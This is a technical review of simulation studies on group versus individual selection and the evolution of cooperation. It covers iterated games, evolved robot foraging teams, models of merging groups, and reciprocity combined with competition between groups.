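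Group and individual selection do equally well if the move that is best for a player is also best for its group. The no-conflict game in the table is a Prisoners' Delight, Cooney's name for a game with payoffs in the order CC > DC > CD > DD. In this game, a lone defector among cooperators earns 2.8, the lowest score in the population, and its group also scores lowest, so either scheme removes it.

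Group and individual selection can produce equally good groups but different best individuals. If CC = 0.5, CD = 0.6, DC = 0.2 and DD = 0.1, being defected against is slightly better than mutual cooperation. A mutant that defects in a group of cooperators earns only 1.4, but each of its seven partners earns 3.6 instead of 3.5, so the best individual in the population belongs to a group that contains a defector. The best groups were fully cooperative under both schemes, but Ladley and colleagues found that individual selection produced the best individual in a small area of such games, which they attributed to noise in the selection process.

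Group selection produced the best individual in nearly half of all games, mostly the same ones where it produced the best groups. The other cases were scattered. A strategy can score very highly while it is rare and do worse as it spreads, so the top score depends partly on which generation the researchers examine.

### Unlike moves that pay both players equally

In 2011 Ladley and colleagues found only one region in which individual selection gave a higher average payoff than group selection, where the CD and DC payoffs are equal and above 0.5. They argued that a group in such a game needs a balance between the two moves, and that individual selection restores the balance by itself. When one move becomes too common, players of the other earn more and multiply. Group selection draws parents from all members of the winning groups, so it corrects an imbalance more slowly.

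The argument is sound, though limited. When CD equals DC, the two players in a pair earn the same, so neither can gain at the other's expense. In the table's equal-payoff game, cooperators and defectors earn the same on average when 64 percent of a randomly mixed population cooperates, and this share also gives the population its highest average payoff. In the unequal-payoff game, individual selection pushes towards 57 percent cooperators, while the best group would have 75 to 88 percent.

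Two years later Ladley and colleagues placed these same games in the area where group selection produces better groups. They examined the equal-pay game separately and found group selection produced the best groups and individual selection the best individuals. Individual scores are high because a player does best when everyone else makes the other move. A single defector among seven cooperators earns 7 per round, while a defector in the best mix earns 5.2. Random regrouping sometimes creates such lopsided groups, whose total is only 35.

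The disagreement may arise partly because the 2011 comparison used the average payoff of the whole population, while the 2013 comparison used the score of the best group. Copying protects the best group, but the average also includes the four new groups formed in each generation. Even so, group selection does better on both measures in a simple calculation with fixed moves, where a group of five cooperators and three defectors totals 40.6 and randomly formed groups average at most 38. The evolved strategies could react to their partners, which may have changed the result.

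### Locking into the worse convention

In the 2013 draft, individual selection produces better groups in coordination games, where the players do best if all make the same move. These games have two conventions, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting, and one has a higher payoff. Ladley and colleagues suggested that when the payoffs are nearly equal, a population may settle on the worse convention by chance. They argued that under group selection, a player who then switches moves lowers the group's score, and the group disappears. Under individual selection, the switch raises the player's own score, so it spreads through the whole population.

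Their example is the coordination game in the table, with CC = 0.5, CD = 0.3, DC = 0 and DD = 0.4. Suppose all 64 players defect, so each earns 2.8 per round. The next table shows what happens in a group where some players switch to cooperation.

| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator | Each defector | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 2.8 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 16.6 |
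| 4 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 0 | 23.1 |
| 8 | 3.5 | | 28.0 |

A lone cooperator earns 2.1, less than the 2.4 its group-mates earn and the 2.8 that defectors earn in the other groups. This is the lowest score in the population, so individual selection removes the cooperator just as group selection does. The cooperator beats each partner head to head, by 0.3 to 0, but the algorithm ranks total scores. The draft is inconsistent on this point, because a player who changes strategy reduces its own score in one sentence and increases it a few sentences later.

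Individual selection can still escape defection more easily than group selection, but this requires several cooperators at once. Five cooperators in the same group outscore every defector in the population, whereas group selection favours the group only once it has seven. If the cooperators are spread across the groups at random, they earn more than defectors on average once there are 11 of them among the 64 players.

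Individual selection is also less likely to settle on defection in the first place. If half of a randomly mixed population cooperates, cooperators earn 0.4 per game and defectors 0.2, so individual selection moves towards cooperation, the better convention. Group selection favours groups whose members nearly all make the same move, whichever move it is. For example, a group with one cooperator totals 18.9 and beats a group with five, which totals 16.9.

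The way the program builds new groups makes the escape even harder. Suppose one group of eight cooperators has formed and the other seven groups all defect. The program copies the cooperative group once, along with three of the others, and fills the remaining four groups with children of the 32 members of the copied groups. If each child plays like one of its parents, a quarter of the children cooperate, and mixed groups score badly. The chance that a new group contains at least seven cooperators is about 0.04 percent, so a second cooperative group would take about 650 of a run's 1,000 generations to appear.

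In Cooney's model, groups that do well produce whole copies of themselves, and the outcome is the opposite. He proves that in coordination games any competition between groups, however weak, eventually brings every group to full cooperation, provided that some groups start out close to it. A fully cooperative group keeps multiplying because its copies inherit its composition. Scoring groups as a whole therefore does not by itself cause lock-in, which also depends on how the groups reproduce.

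The advantage of individual selection also depends on which player gains from a mismatch. Swapping the CD and DC payoffs in the example gives the defector 0.3 and the cooperator nothing, but leaves every group total the same. In a half-cooperating population, defectors now earn 0.35 on average and cooperators earn 0.25, so individual selection leads to the worse convention. Cooperators do better only when they make up more than two thirds of the population. Both coordination games that Ladley and colleagues describe reward the mismatched player who follows the better convention.

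These results assume fixed moves, and strategies that react to their partners can escape mutual defection much more easily. Two tit-for-tat players in a group of defectors lose 0.1 point to each defector in the first round, then earn 0.5 per round from each other. Over 200 rounds each totals 579.4 points, against 560 for defectors in other groups, and their group's total rises from 4,480 to 4,514, so both individual and group selection favour them. A lone tit-for-tat player scores 559.3 and disappears under either scheme, so two must appear in the same group at the same time.

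In the abstract of the published article, Ladley and colleagues report that group rewards beat individual and mixed rewards in most types of games. In BusinessTech they add that individual rewards work best when individual and group interests are aligned. That description fits both equal-pay games and coordination games, and neither text gives payoffs, so it remains unclear which of the two regions favours individual selection. The case for coordination games is somewhat better, because it is based on ten times as many runs per game and the arithmetic supports it for at least some payoffs. However, the accompanying explanation, that a lone player gains by switching, is wrong for the example given.

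### Mixing the rules

To separate the effect of group scoring from that of keeping winning groups together, Ladley and colleagues gave each player a fitness of

(1 − α) × own score + α × average score in the group

and removed every player whose fitness was below the median. A survivor then stayed in its group with probability β, and otherwise moved to a random group. Offspring of the survivors filled the empty places.

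Setting α = 0 and β = 0 gives the original individual selection, and α = 1 and β = 1 gives the original group selection. The other two extremes are new. With α = 0 and β = 1, survival depends on a player's own score, but survivors stay where they are. With α = 1 and β = 0, survival depends on the group's score, and the survivors then scatter. Ladley and colleagues tried all 121 combinations of α and β in steps of 0.1.

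Averaged over all 14,641 games, the best group scores rose with both α and β and were highest when both equalled 1. The best individual scores were also highest when fitness depended only on the group (α = 1), and they rose with β too, but less than with α. Partial weights did not beat pure group selection on average, although firms often mix team and individual bonuses to discourage free riders.

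The average hides large differences between games, as the three that Ladley and colleagues examined singly make clear.

| Game | CC | CD | DC | DD | What gave the best groups | What gave the best individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | High α, any β | High β, intermediate α |
| Unlike moves, equal pay | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | High β | Low α, low β |
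| Coordination | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Some weight on the player's own score, any β | The same |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the scoring produced the cooperation. A lone defector among unconditional cooperators raises its own score by 1.4 and lowers its group's average by 0.175, so it gains fitness when α is below 8/9. Of the values tried, only 0.9 and 1 would stop it without retaliation. At α = 1, selection acts only between groups. Random groups of eight differ by chance, with an eighth of the total variance between them on average, which is enough for selection to raise cooperation.

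The best individuals in this game appeared at intermediate α, where a player could defect now and then without losing much fitness through its group. This worked only in groups that stayed together, because when survivors scattered, the occasional defectors sometimes ended up in the same group and did badly.

The outcome of the equal-pay game depended mainly on β. A group with a good balance of cooperators and defectors keeps that balance only if its members stay together, because reshuffling replaces it with a random mix. Ladley and colleagues say that scores are highest when the two types are equally common. With fixed moves, though, a group of eight scores slightly higher with three defectors than with four (40.6 against 39.2), because mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection.

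The coordination game mirrors the earlier one, with defection as the better convention. Here a small individual component in the fitness was enough to remove the disadvantage of group selection, possibly because fewer members of a group then need to switch to defection. In a population of cooperators, defectors have to outscore the 3.5 that everyone else earns. This requires all eight members of a group to switch at α = 1, at least seven at α = 0.8, and at least six at α = 0.

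Keeping cooperators together doesn't explain the success of group selection in the prisoner's dilemma, because scattering the survivors made no difference when α was high. But this is a weak test of persistent groups in general. Even at β = 1 with individual scoring, newcomers fill half the places in every generation, and they come from the whole population rather than the group they join. Children rarely live with their parents, so the groups can't build up the kind of relatedness that matters in the mathematical models.

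### Limits of the design

In both schemes, the program keeps the better half of the population and breeds from it at random. This selection method can affect whether cooperation evolves. In *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013) evolved 1,000 players of a single-round prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 generations under five selection methods, varying the benefit of cooperation and the relatedness of partners. When players reproduced in proportion to their scores, cooperation could invade if relatedness exceeded the cost divided by the benefit, as in Hamilton's rule. When the best half reproduced equally, relatedness had to exceed 1/2, whether the benefit was slightly more than the cost or five times as much.

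The fraction of the population that reproduces also affects the outcome. If only the best fifth reproduces, cooperation can invade when relatedness is above 0.2 and defection can invade when it is below 0.8, so the two coexist between those values. Lichocki and colleagues did not study repeated games, so their thresholds don't carry over directly to strategies that can retaliate. But Ladley and colleagues tested only one rule for individual selection, and a different cut-off might move the borders on their maps.

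All groups have eight members, so the program ranks them the same way whether it uses their total or their average. With unequal groups the choice would matter. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a group of ten defectors who all play one another totals 18 points per round, and a group of five cooperators totals only 10, although each cooperator earns more than each defector. Ranking by total would put the defectors first only because their group is larger.

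The players meet in pairs, so a player can punish one cheat and keep cooperating with everyone else. Ladley and colleagues chose pairs over games for the whole group because pairs allow a wider range of strategies. When a group makes a single shared product, withholding effort to punish a cheat also hurts the cooperative members, so reciprocity would probably be less effective and individual selection might do worse than it does here.

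The survey did not include players who make mistakes. Mistakes would weaken group selection by making the scores of copied groups less steady, and they might help individual selection keep defectors out. The size of either effect is unknown.

Such variations are hard to check with the original program, because CoMSES, an online catalogue of computational models, lists no code for the simulation by Ladley and colleagues. The drafts describe the algorithm closely enough to rebuild it, except for details such as how it breaks ties. Tie-breaking could matter in the many games with equal payoffs.

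The programmer fixes α and β before each run, so the level of selection cannot change during a run or arise from competition between groups.

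## Simulated robot teams: the level of selection and the make-up of the team

In the simulations by Ladley and colleagues, the members of a new group were no more closely related than any other players, but engineers who evolve controllers for robot teams often give every member of a team the same genome. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) compared teams of clones with teams of unrelated robots, testing each kind under selection by individual scores and under selection by team scores.

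The robots looked for objects and carried them to a target area. This is not an iterated matrix game, because it has no payoff table and no sequence of moves to answer. The robots' controllers have no memory, so a robot cannot punish a partner for what it did earlier, and direct reciprocity is impossible. The experiment is still relevant because it varies relatedness and the level of selection separately, and because a robot's own score conflicts with its team's in one of the tasks. Any cooperation in that task has to come from how the program forms and selects teams.

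### Four ways to breed a team

All four algorithms choose parents in proportion to their scores. A team's score is the sum of its members' scores.

| Team and level of selection | Choosing parents | Building a new team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clones, individual selection | Two robots from the whole population, by their own scores | Recombine their genomes, mutate the result, then copy it to all ten members |
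| Clones, group selection | Two teams, by their total scores | Recombine the two teams' genomes, mutate the result, then copy it to all ten members |
| Mixed, individual selection | Two robots from the whole population, by their own scores | Recombine and mutate to make one member, then choose new parents for the next |
| Mixed, group selection | Two teams, by their total scores, then a random member of each | Recombine and mutate to make one member, then choose new parents for the next |

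Each new generation replaces the old one completely, and no algorithm carries a robot or a team over unchanged. Crossover occurs with a probability of 5 percent, and mutation flips each bit with the same probability. A genome has 256 bits, which encode the 32 connection weights of a small neural network, so mutation flips about 13 bits on average in each new genome.

### The foraging tasks

Ten simulated robots, each 2 centimetres wide, moved around an arena 50 centimetres square and earned points by taking tokens to a strip beside the arena's one white wall. One robot could move a small token, but moving a large token took at least two robots.

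| Task | Tokens | Points | Most a team can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation needed | 6 small | 1 to the robot that delivers the token | 6 |
| Cooperation at no cost | 4 large | 1 to every team member, whoever delivers it | 40 |
| Costly cooperation | 6 small and 4 large | As above for each kind | 46 |

In the costly task, a robot gets its point for a large token even if it was collecting small tokens at the time. Robots that leave the large tokens to others therefore outscore the teammates that carry them.

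Waibel and colleagues evolved 100 teams of ten robots for 300 generations, with 20 runs for each combination of algorithm and task. Each team had ten three-minute trials per generation, starting from random positions. The researchers then tested the best team from each run in 1,000 more trials and compared the algorithms with rank-sum tests. The P values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the algorithms were equally good.

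### Why the level of selection did not matter for clones

Clone teams did equally well under individual and group selection in all three tasks (P = 0.337, 0.839 and 0.310), because a clone team's genome has the same chance of reproducing either way. If a team earns 2 percent of all the points in the population, it has a 2 percent chance of being picked as a parent under group selection. Under individual selection, the chances of its ten members add up to 2 percent, however they divide the points, and all ten carry the same genome.

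The argument depends on the chance of reproduction being proportional to the score. If only the top scorers reproduced, individual selection might favour a genome whose clones scored very unequally, because one lucky clone would be enough to pass the genome on. When Waibel and colleagues let only the best 30 percent reproduce, they again found no significant difference between the levels of selection in any task (P = 0.350, 0.903 and 0.394).

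The relatedness thresholds that Lichocki and colleagues derived for a single-round prisoner's dilemma suggest that cooperation among clones should survive other selection methods too. In a tournament, for example, where the best of a few randomly drawn players reproduces, cooperation can invade if relatedness exceeds 1 divided by the number drawn. For every method they studied, the threshold lies between 0, the relatedness of unrelated players, and 1, the relatedness of clones.

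### When robots can work alone

In the task that needed no cooperation, mixed teams under individual selection did best. They collected every token in most trials and did better than clonal teams under either individual selection (P < 0.001) or group selection (P < 0.006). Mixed teams under group selection did worse than all the others (P < 0.002 in each comparison).

Group selection gives a good genome in a mixed team very little credit. When a robot earns one more point by delivering a token, individual selection raises that robot's chance of reproducing in proportion. Group selection raises the whole team's chance by the same amount and then picks a member at random, so the robot and its nine teammates each get a tenth of the benefit. Whether a genome survives therefore depends largely on how good its teammates are.

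The advantage of mixed teams over clones came from testing more genomes. A population of 1,000 unrelated robots tests 1,000 genomes per generation, whereas 100 teams of clones test only 100, though each is tested ten times as often. To remove this difference, Waibel and colleagues gave clone teams one trial instead of ten and cut the mixed population to 100 robots, so that every algorithm tested 100 genomes ten times each. Mixed teams under individual selection then no longer did better than clones (P > 0.597 in each comparison), while mixed teams under group selection were still the worst (P < 0.001).

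### When robots must work together

Clones did much better than mixed teams when all the tokens were large (P < 0.001 in each comparison), with best scores up to 70 percent higher. The level of selection made no significant difference to mixed teams (P = 0.365). All members of a team get the same score in this task, so a robot is equally likely to be selected by its own score or as a random member of a team selected by its total score.

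Equalising the number of genomes did not remove the clones' lead, so the researchers also removed the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of telling how much each member contributed to a team's result. In these control runs, the ten points for a large token went only to the two robots that carried it, five each. Individual selection then worked better than group selection for mixed teams (P < 0.001), because it could reward the robots that had earned the points, but clones still did better than mixed teams under either kind of selection.

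Waibel and colleagues suggest that a robot in a mixed team has a harder problem because it must work with nine different teammates, who change every generation, while a clone only has to work well with copies of itself.

### When cooperation is costly

Clones also scored highest in the costly task (P < 0.001 in each comparison). Mixed teams had similar total scores under individual and group selection (P = 0.490), but they collected different tokens. Under individual selection, they collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. Under group selection, they collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones, as the clones did. A large token is worth ten small ones to the team, so a team with a few large tokens and hardly any small ones could match the total of a team with mostly small ones.

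Group selection therefore protected cooperation in mixed teams, but this did not lead to higher scores because group selection was inefficient at picking out robots that foraged well.

With equal numbers of genomes and known contributions, the results matched those of the cooperative task. Mixed teams did better under individual selection than under group selection (P < 0.001), but not as well as clones under either individual selection (P < 0.015) or group selection (P < 0.003).

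Waibel and colleagues then tested whether the payment rule caused the neglect of large tokens. They evolved mixed teams under individual selection and paid only the carriers for the first 300 generations. By then, the robots collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. After the rule changed to pay every team member, this preference reversed by generation 500, and the teams' scores fell significantly (P < 0.001). Average individual scores also fell, because selection favors robots that do better than their competitors even if all of them end up worse off. The robots never gave up large tokens entirely, since their simple networks could not reliably tell the two sizes apart.

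In *Evolution of Altruistic Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues reached a similar result with a simpler model of 20 foraging ants. A small item earned 1 point for the ant that collected it, while a large item earned 16 points for the team, or 0.8 per ant. Clones scored significantly higher than mixed teams, and the level of selection made no significant difference to the clones. The ants evolved only thresholds for switching between ready-made behaviours, not the skill of moving objects, so the clones' advantage does not depend on the difficulty of steering a robot.

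### Rebuilding a team and copying it whole

Waibel and colleagues advise against group selection for mixed teams in tasks that need no specialists, but their algorithm cannot preserve a good combination of robots. A mixed team that scored twice the average would earn 2 percent of all points. Each new team draws 20 parents, so about two thirds of new teams would have no parent from that mixed team, and the rest would usually have just one.

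Ladley and colleagues copy winning groups intact, so a mixed group's score can pass to the next generation. Copying probably doesn't fully explain their better results with group selection, since their prisoner's dilemma results held even when the survivors were scattered. But those survivors kept their strategies unchanged, whereas the robots' genomes changed in every generation and their scores depended on random starting positions, so selection needed a much stronger signal. Waibel and colleagues did not test copying mixed teams whole.

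### Groups that form and grow during evolution

In all these programs the researcher sets the group size. Wu and Banzhaf (2011), in *Evolutionary transition through a new multilevel selection model*, worked on a model in which group size evolves. Wu (2011), in *A Route to the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes the model in full and tests it on a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff and provides 5 units, which the other members of its group share equally. A single gene determines whether a player cooperates, so these players cannot reciprocate either.

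The program starts by putting 200 players into 100 pairs and scoring each player and each pair, whose score is its members' average. Every generation then has two parts:

- **Merging.** The program picks two groups, with a chance proportional to their scores, and combines copies of them into a larger group. The original groups remain, so a player can belong to several groups at once. When there are too many groups, the program deletes one, and low-scoring groups are the most likely to go.
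- **Reproduction.** The program picks a group by its score, then a member of that group by its own score. The member's offspring takes the place of a low-scoring player in every group to which that player belonged.

A merged group's share of cooperators lies between those of the two original groups, so the merged group scores higher than one of them but never higher than both. Splitting a group, as in Traulsen and Nowak's model, has a stronger effect, because one half usually has a larger share of cooperators than the original group.

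Wu ran the program 20 times at each of several values of w, the strength of selection. The program multiplies the costs and benefits by w, then adds them to a basic score of 10. Half the players cooperated at the start. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only cooperators.

| Selection strength (w) | Full algorithm | Average generations needed | Without group selection | Without merging |
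|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 441 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 292 | 5% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 313 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 371 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 645 | 0% | 95% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,174 | 0% | 0% |

Cooperators also took over every time when they started as only 10 percent of the population. Wu concludes that group selection is essential and that merging speeds up the process. At w = 10 without merging, neither type had taken over after 5,000 generations.

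The runs without merging are weaker evidence for group selection than they seem. With only the original pairs left, choosing a pair by its average score and then a member by its own score gives every player the same chance as individual selection would. The level of selection made no difference for clones for the same reason. Cooperators still won at most strengths, probably because the pairs never broke up. At w = 1, an exploited cooperator scores 9, the lowest possible score, and is likely to be replaced, while two cooperators in the same pair score 14 each and tend to stay.

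Group selection makes a difference once groups merge. High-scoring groups merge more often, so their members belong to more groups and have more chances to reproduce. Under individual selection, belonging to more groups does not increase those chances.

Wu also compared the algorithm with an improved version of the Traulsen model, using groups of five. In 1,000 runs that started with one cooperator and 199 defectors, cooperators took over in 54.4 percent of runs with Wu's algorithm and 3.1 percent with the Traulsen model. Wu attributes the difference to the algorithm starting with pairs, since selection between groups is stronger when groups are small. When cooperators were common at the start, the Traulsen model was usually faster. At w = 10, it took 126 generations, while Wu's algorithm took 1,174.

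Dominique Chu and David Barnes built a model with three levels, in which the agents at one level serve as the genes of an agent at the next. Cooperators could barely take over, which is partly why Chu and Barnes rejected multilevel selection. Wu replies that their middle level scored agents by their own payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, which rewards defectors, and not by how well they did as groups.

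### Teams that need specialists

Waibel and colleagues left out tasks that reward specialisation, where clones might be at a disadvantage. Wu tested a simple version of such a task. Each player had one skill from a set of 5, 10, 15 or 20, and a group's score rose for every skill that at least one of its cooperators had. All runs produced groups of cooperators that together had every skill. With 20 skills this took about 300 generations, and in typical runs cooperation spread before the missing skills appeared.

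Wu then multiplied the individual score of players with one skill, called leaders, by up to 64. Individual scores favoured becoming a leader, but the best groups still contained every skill. In a typical run with groups of at most 20 players, five skills and a multiplier of 64, the best group had 16 leaders and one player with each of the other four skills. These four players resemble the self-sacrificers of Ladley and colleagues.

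### Work since 2025

Waibel and colleagues had left open the problem of teams of partly related robots, which fall between ten clones and ten unrelated robots. *SwarmCoDe* (2026) has since described swarms made up of several clonal families. Each robot design uses a genetic tag, a short string of bits, to choose partner designs. The program includes at least one robot of each chosen design and fills the remaining places with clones, in proportions set by another evolved gene. A swarm can therefore have hundreds of robots while the evolving population is much smaller.

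*SwarmCoDe* also combines group and individual credit. A design's success depends mainly on the whole swarm's performance, but the algorithm penalises any design that does not contribute positively. It ignores the exact size of a contribution, because that would depend on how many copies of the design were in the swarm.

Other simulations give every member of a group the same controller and look for differences in behaviour. In *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026), all the agents in a group share the parameters that govern their behaviour, and an optimiser selects these parameters by the group's score. The score rewards groups for gaining resources and for keeping their members alive. It can leave out resources that members take from one another, because these transfers don't change the group's total, so selection at the group level doesn't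 reward winning them.

The rule for turning members' scores into a group score can matter as much as the decision to score groups. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (2025) reports runs with 100 agents in groups of four, in which descendants of the best group replaced the worst group each generation. Median fitness reached 48.5 when a group's score was the sum of its members' scores, and 149 when it was the score of the fittest member alone. The suggested explanation is that strong members protect weaker ones, which keeps more variety in the population for later improvement. No agent gave up fitness to help another, so this result concerns the search for good solutions and not the problem of free riders.

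Similar design choices now come up in teams of language-model agents, where a program usually revises agents after reviewing their work instead of breeding them. *EvoTeam* (2026) describes a system that keeps rules for working together with the team that developed them, while each agent takes its skills to other teams. This divides inheritance between the group and the individual, which the robot algorithms could not do. In *EVOCHAMBER* (2026), every agent regularly gets tasks so that a few strong agents do not dominate team selection. Credit assignment is still a problem. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes how difficult it is to decide which agent is responsible when a team fails.

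## Simulations in which groups compete and members migrate

Ladley and colleagues ranked groups by score and copied the best, so they set the strength of selection between groups. In other simulations, groups meet in contests while their members compete with one another and move between groups. The programmer still writes the rules of the contest, but selection between groups has an effect only if the groups differ when they meet and the more cooperative one tends to win.

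### Competition as a choice among equilibria

In *Group selection among alternative evolutionarily stable strategies* (1990), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson described how groups can stay different despite migration. Some games have more than one stable outcome, and separate groups may settle on different ones. Selection within each group then works against newcomers who play differently.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat outscores always defect only once it makes up more than a small share of a group. A group of reciprocators can therefore take in many defectors and recover, but a lone reciprocator in a group of defectors dies out. In the one-shot game, a single migrating defector can spread defection through a cooperative group.

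Competition between groups then only selects among outcomes that selection within groups already maintains. A teaching module from the Cultural Evolution Society explains that if groups reach different equilibria and pass them on, the fitter equilibria may persist or spread to other groups. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* gives a numerical example with the stag hunt, a coordination game in which everyone does best if all cooperate. When groups did not compete, half ended with only cooperators and half with only defectors. With competition, groups first moved towards both outcomes, but after several thousand time steps the population had settled on cooperation.

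The argument assumes that repeated play can sustain cooperation within a group. García and van Veelen's proof that a population can evolve away from any equilibrium gives some reason to doubt this. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) tested repetition and group competition separately and then together.

### Giving amounts

Each player in this model starts with an endowment of 1. The first player gives any part of it to the second, and the amount given doubles. The second player then gives back any part of their own endowment, which also doubles. If both give everything, each ends with 2, and if neither gives anything, each keeps 1. If one gives everything and the other gives nothing, the giver ends with 0 and the other with 3. When players give either everything or nothing, this is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.

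A strategy has two parts, an opening transfer and a rule for answering the partner's last transfer. In the main version, the rule is a straight line set by two numbers, the reply to a partner who gave nothing and the reply to a partner who gave everything.

| Kind of reciprocity | Reply to nothing | Reply to everything | Where two such players end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | Where they started |
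| Escalating | More than 0 | 1 | Both give everything |
| De-escalating | 0 | Less than 1 | Both give nothing |
| Ambiguous | More than 0 | Less than 1 | Somewhere in between |

An ambiguous reciprocator gives more than a stingy partner did and less than a generous one did. Strategies with two dimensions, an opening transfer and one number defining a straight-line response to the partner's transfer, can be perfect, escalating or de-escalating. Ambiguous strategies need a third dimension, and a fourth allows responses that are not straight lines.

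The population consists of 40 groups of 24. Efferson and colleagues simulated three scenarios:

- **Repeated interactions.** Players meet only members of their own group, and groups do not compete.
- **Group competition.** Groups meet in pairs. Everyone plays a single game with a member of their own group and another with a member of the other group, using a separate strategy for each.
- **Joint.** The same as group competition, except that the games within a group are repeated 100 times.

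Efferson and colleagues varied six features: the number of dimensions (2, 3 or 4), the order of events in a generation (two versions), the number of members who migrate (8 or 16 of the 24), the starting population (perfect reciprocators, selfish players or random strategies), how many groups change places each generation (0, 20 or 40), and how strongly resources affect the outcome of a contest (four levels). The last two matter only where groups compete. That gives 432 combinations for group competition, 432 for the joint scenario, and 72 without competition (36 with one-shot games and 36 with repeated ones). They simulated 50 populations for each of the 936 combinations, or 46,800 in all.

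### How ambiguous strategies undo cooperation

Repeated interactions led to cooperation under a wide range of conditions when strategies had two dimensions, but with three or four dimensions, cooperative strategies often spread and never lasted. Raising the number of repetitions from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, and neither did quadrupling the transfers. Reducing migration almost to zero helped only slightly.

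Small calculations show why. Suppose everyone opens with a full transfer and answers a full transfer with another. All players then end with 2 per game, whatever they would have given in reply to a transfer of nothing. Since nobody triggers that reply, selection can't act on it, and it drifts. Now suppose a mutant appears that is identical except that it answers a full transfer with 0.9. The table gives the payoffs per game once a long interaction has settled down.

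| Reply to nothing | Two residents | Mutant with a resident | Resident with a mutant | Two mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.86 | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.06 | 1.82 | 1.89 |

If residents would give 0.2 to a partner that gives nothing, they cut their gifts sharply when the mutant gives slightly less, and the mutant loses. If they would give 0.8, they hardly react, so the mutant keeps most of what it saved. It then does better than a resident would against either type, and it takes over even though everyone ends up with a lower payoff. When transfers are doubled, the threshold between these outcomes is 0.5, and above it giving slightly less is always an advantage.

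In the simulations, escalating strategies spread, drifted and gave way to ambiguous ones, which de-escalating strategies then displaced. This is a version of the indirect invasion that García and van Veelen described. Efferson and colleagues found no equilibrium in which ambiguous strategies predominate, so observers of real behaviour should rarely see them. They argue that models should not leave these strategies out for that reason, because a mutation at one end of an escalating player's line is enough to create one.

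Players who remember only one move can thus undo cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, where players either cooperate or defect, earlier studies had found similar breakdowns mainly when players had longer memories. But genetic algorithms that select individuals often recovered from a collapse, because a couple of tit-for-tat players can outscore a population of defectors. Efferson and colleagues found hardly any lasting cooperation under repetition alone, and they warn against generalizing from the prisoner's dilemma.

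Mistakes did not help here, though in the two-move game they can stop drift by exposing how players would respond. Efferson and colleagues repeated the study with transfers that varied randomly around the intended amount. The results for three and four dimensions hardly changed. With two dimensions, mistakes slowed the spread of cooperative strategies so much that repetition no longer produced cooperation before the simulations ended.

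### Why group competition rarely works by itself

In the group competition scenario, cooperation evolved only when migration was low (8 of 24), players migrated before the games, and contest outcomes depended on resources as strongly as the model allowed. If any of these conditions failed, players evolved to give little or nothing.

Migration makes groups more alike, and if it happens after play but before groups compete, it also narrows the payoff gap between them. Suppose each group has 24 players. In half the groups everyone gives everything and ends with 2, and in the other half everyone gives nothing and keeps 1. The cooperative groups hold 48 each and the selfish ones 24. If 16 members of each group then move to random groups, taking their payoffs with them, a cooperative group keeps 8 members with 2 each and gains 16 newcomers with an average of 1.5, for a total of 40. A selfish group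 ends with 32, so the gap shrinks from 24 to 8. With 8 migrants per group, it would shrink to 16.

If players migrate before the games, their payoffs stay in the groups where they earned them. This order is worse for cooperation when groups don't compete, because cooperators who have helped one another then compete with each other for places in the next generation.

| Order of events | Repeated interactions alone | Group competition |
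|---|---|---|
| Migrate, then play | Less favourable: cooperating partners become rivals | More favourable: gains stay in the group until the contest |
| Play, then migrate | More favourable: cooperators compete mostly with others | Less favourable: migrants carry the gains away |

A winning group can also lose its advantage by competing with its own descendants. The winner of a contest founds a new group in the loser's territory, with much the same strategies as its own. If neither group moves, the two compete in the next generation, and a cooperative group faces an equally cooperative one. *The cancellation effect at the group level* named this problem. When all 40 groups change places at random, a winner has only a 1 in 39 chance of next meeting the group it founded.

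Luck can also decide contests between groups. At the lowest setting, the richer group was no more likely to win than the poorer one, so contests could not favour cooperation. Contests were fairly rare, and rarer still between similar groups, because Efferson and colleagues assumed that rivals avoid a fight whose winner they can't predict.

Because of these obstacles, evidence that ancestral groups often fought, and that the fighting killed many people, does not by itself establish that group selection was strong. One would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died.

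### Both mechanisms together

When Efferson and colleagues combined repetition with group competition, cooperation often, but not always, evolved where neither produced it alone. They call this effect super-additive because the level of cooperation was far higher than the sum of what the two produced separately. The effect appeared with high migration, with either order of events, and with contests much less sensitive to resources than group competition alone needed. In one case it appeared when every player started selfish, 16 of 24 members migrated and no group ever moved away from its neighbour.

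Repeated play, rather than group competition, creates the cooperative outcome here, as in Boyd and Richerson's argument. Group competition protects that outcome from drift and ambiguous mutants. Only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in strategies lay between groups. By the two-level Price equation, cooperation in a one-shot game with the same payoffs and groups of 24 would need about 52 percent of the variation to lie between groups, if groups grew in proportion to their payoffs. Repetition greatly reduces the individual advantage that group competition has to overcome. A defector in a one-shot game earns 3 from a cooperator, while the successful ambiguous mutant in the table earns 2.06 from a resident, only slightly more than the 2 that residents earn from each other.

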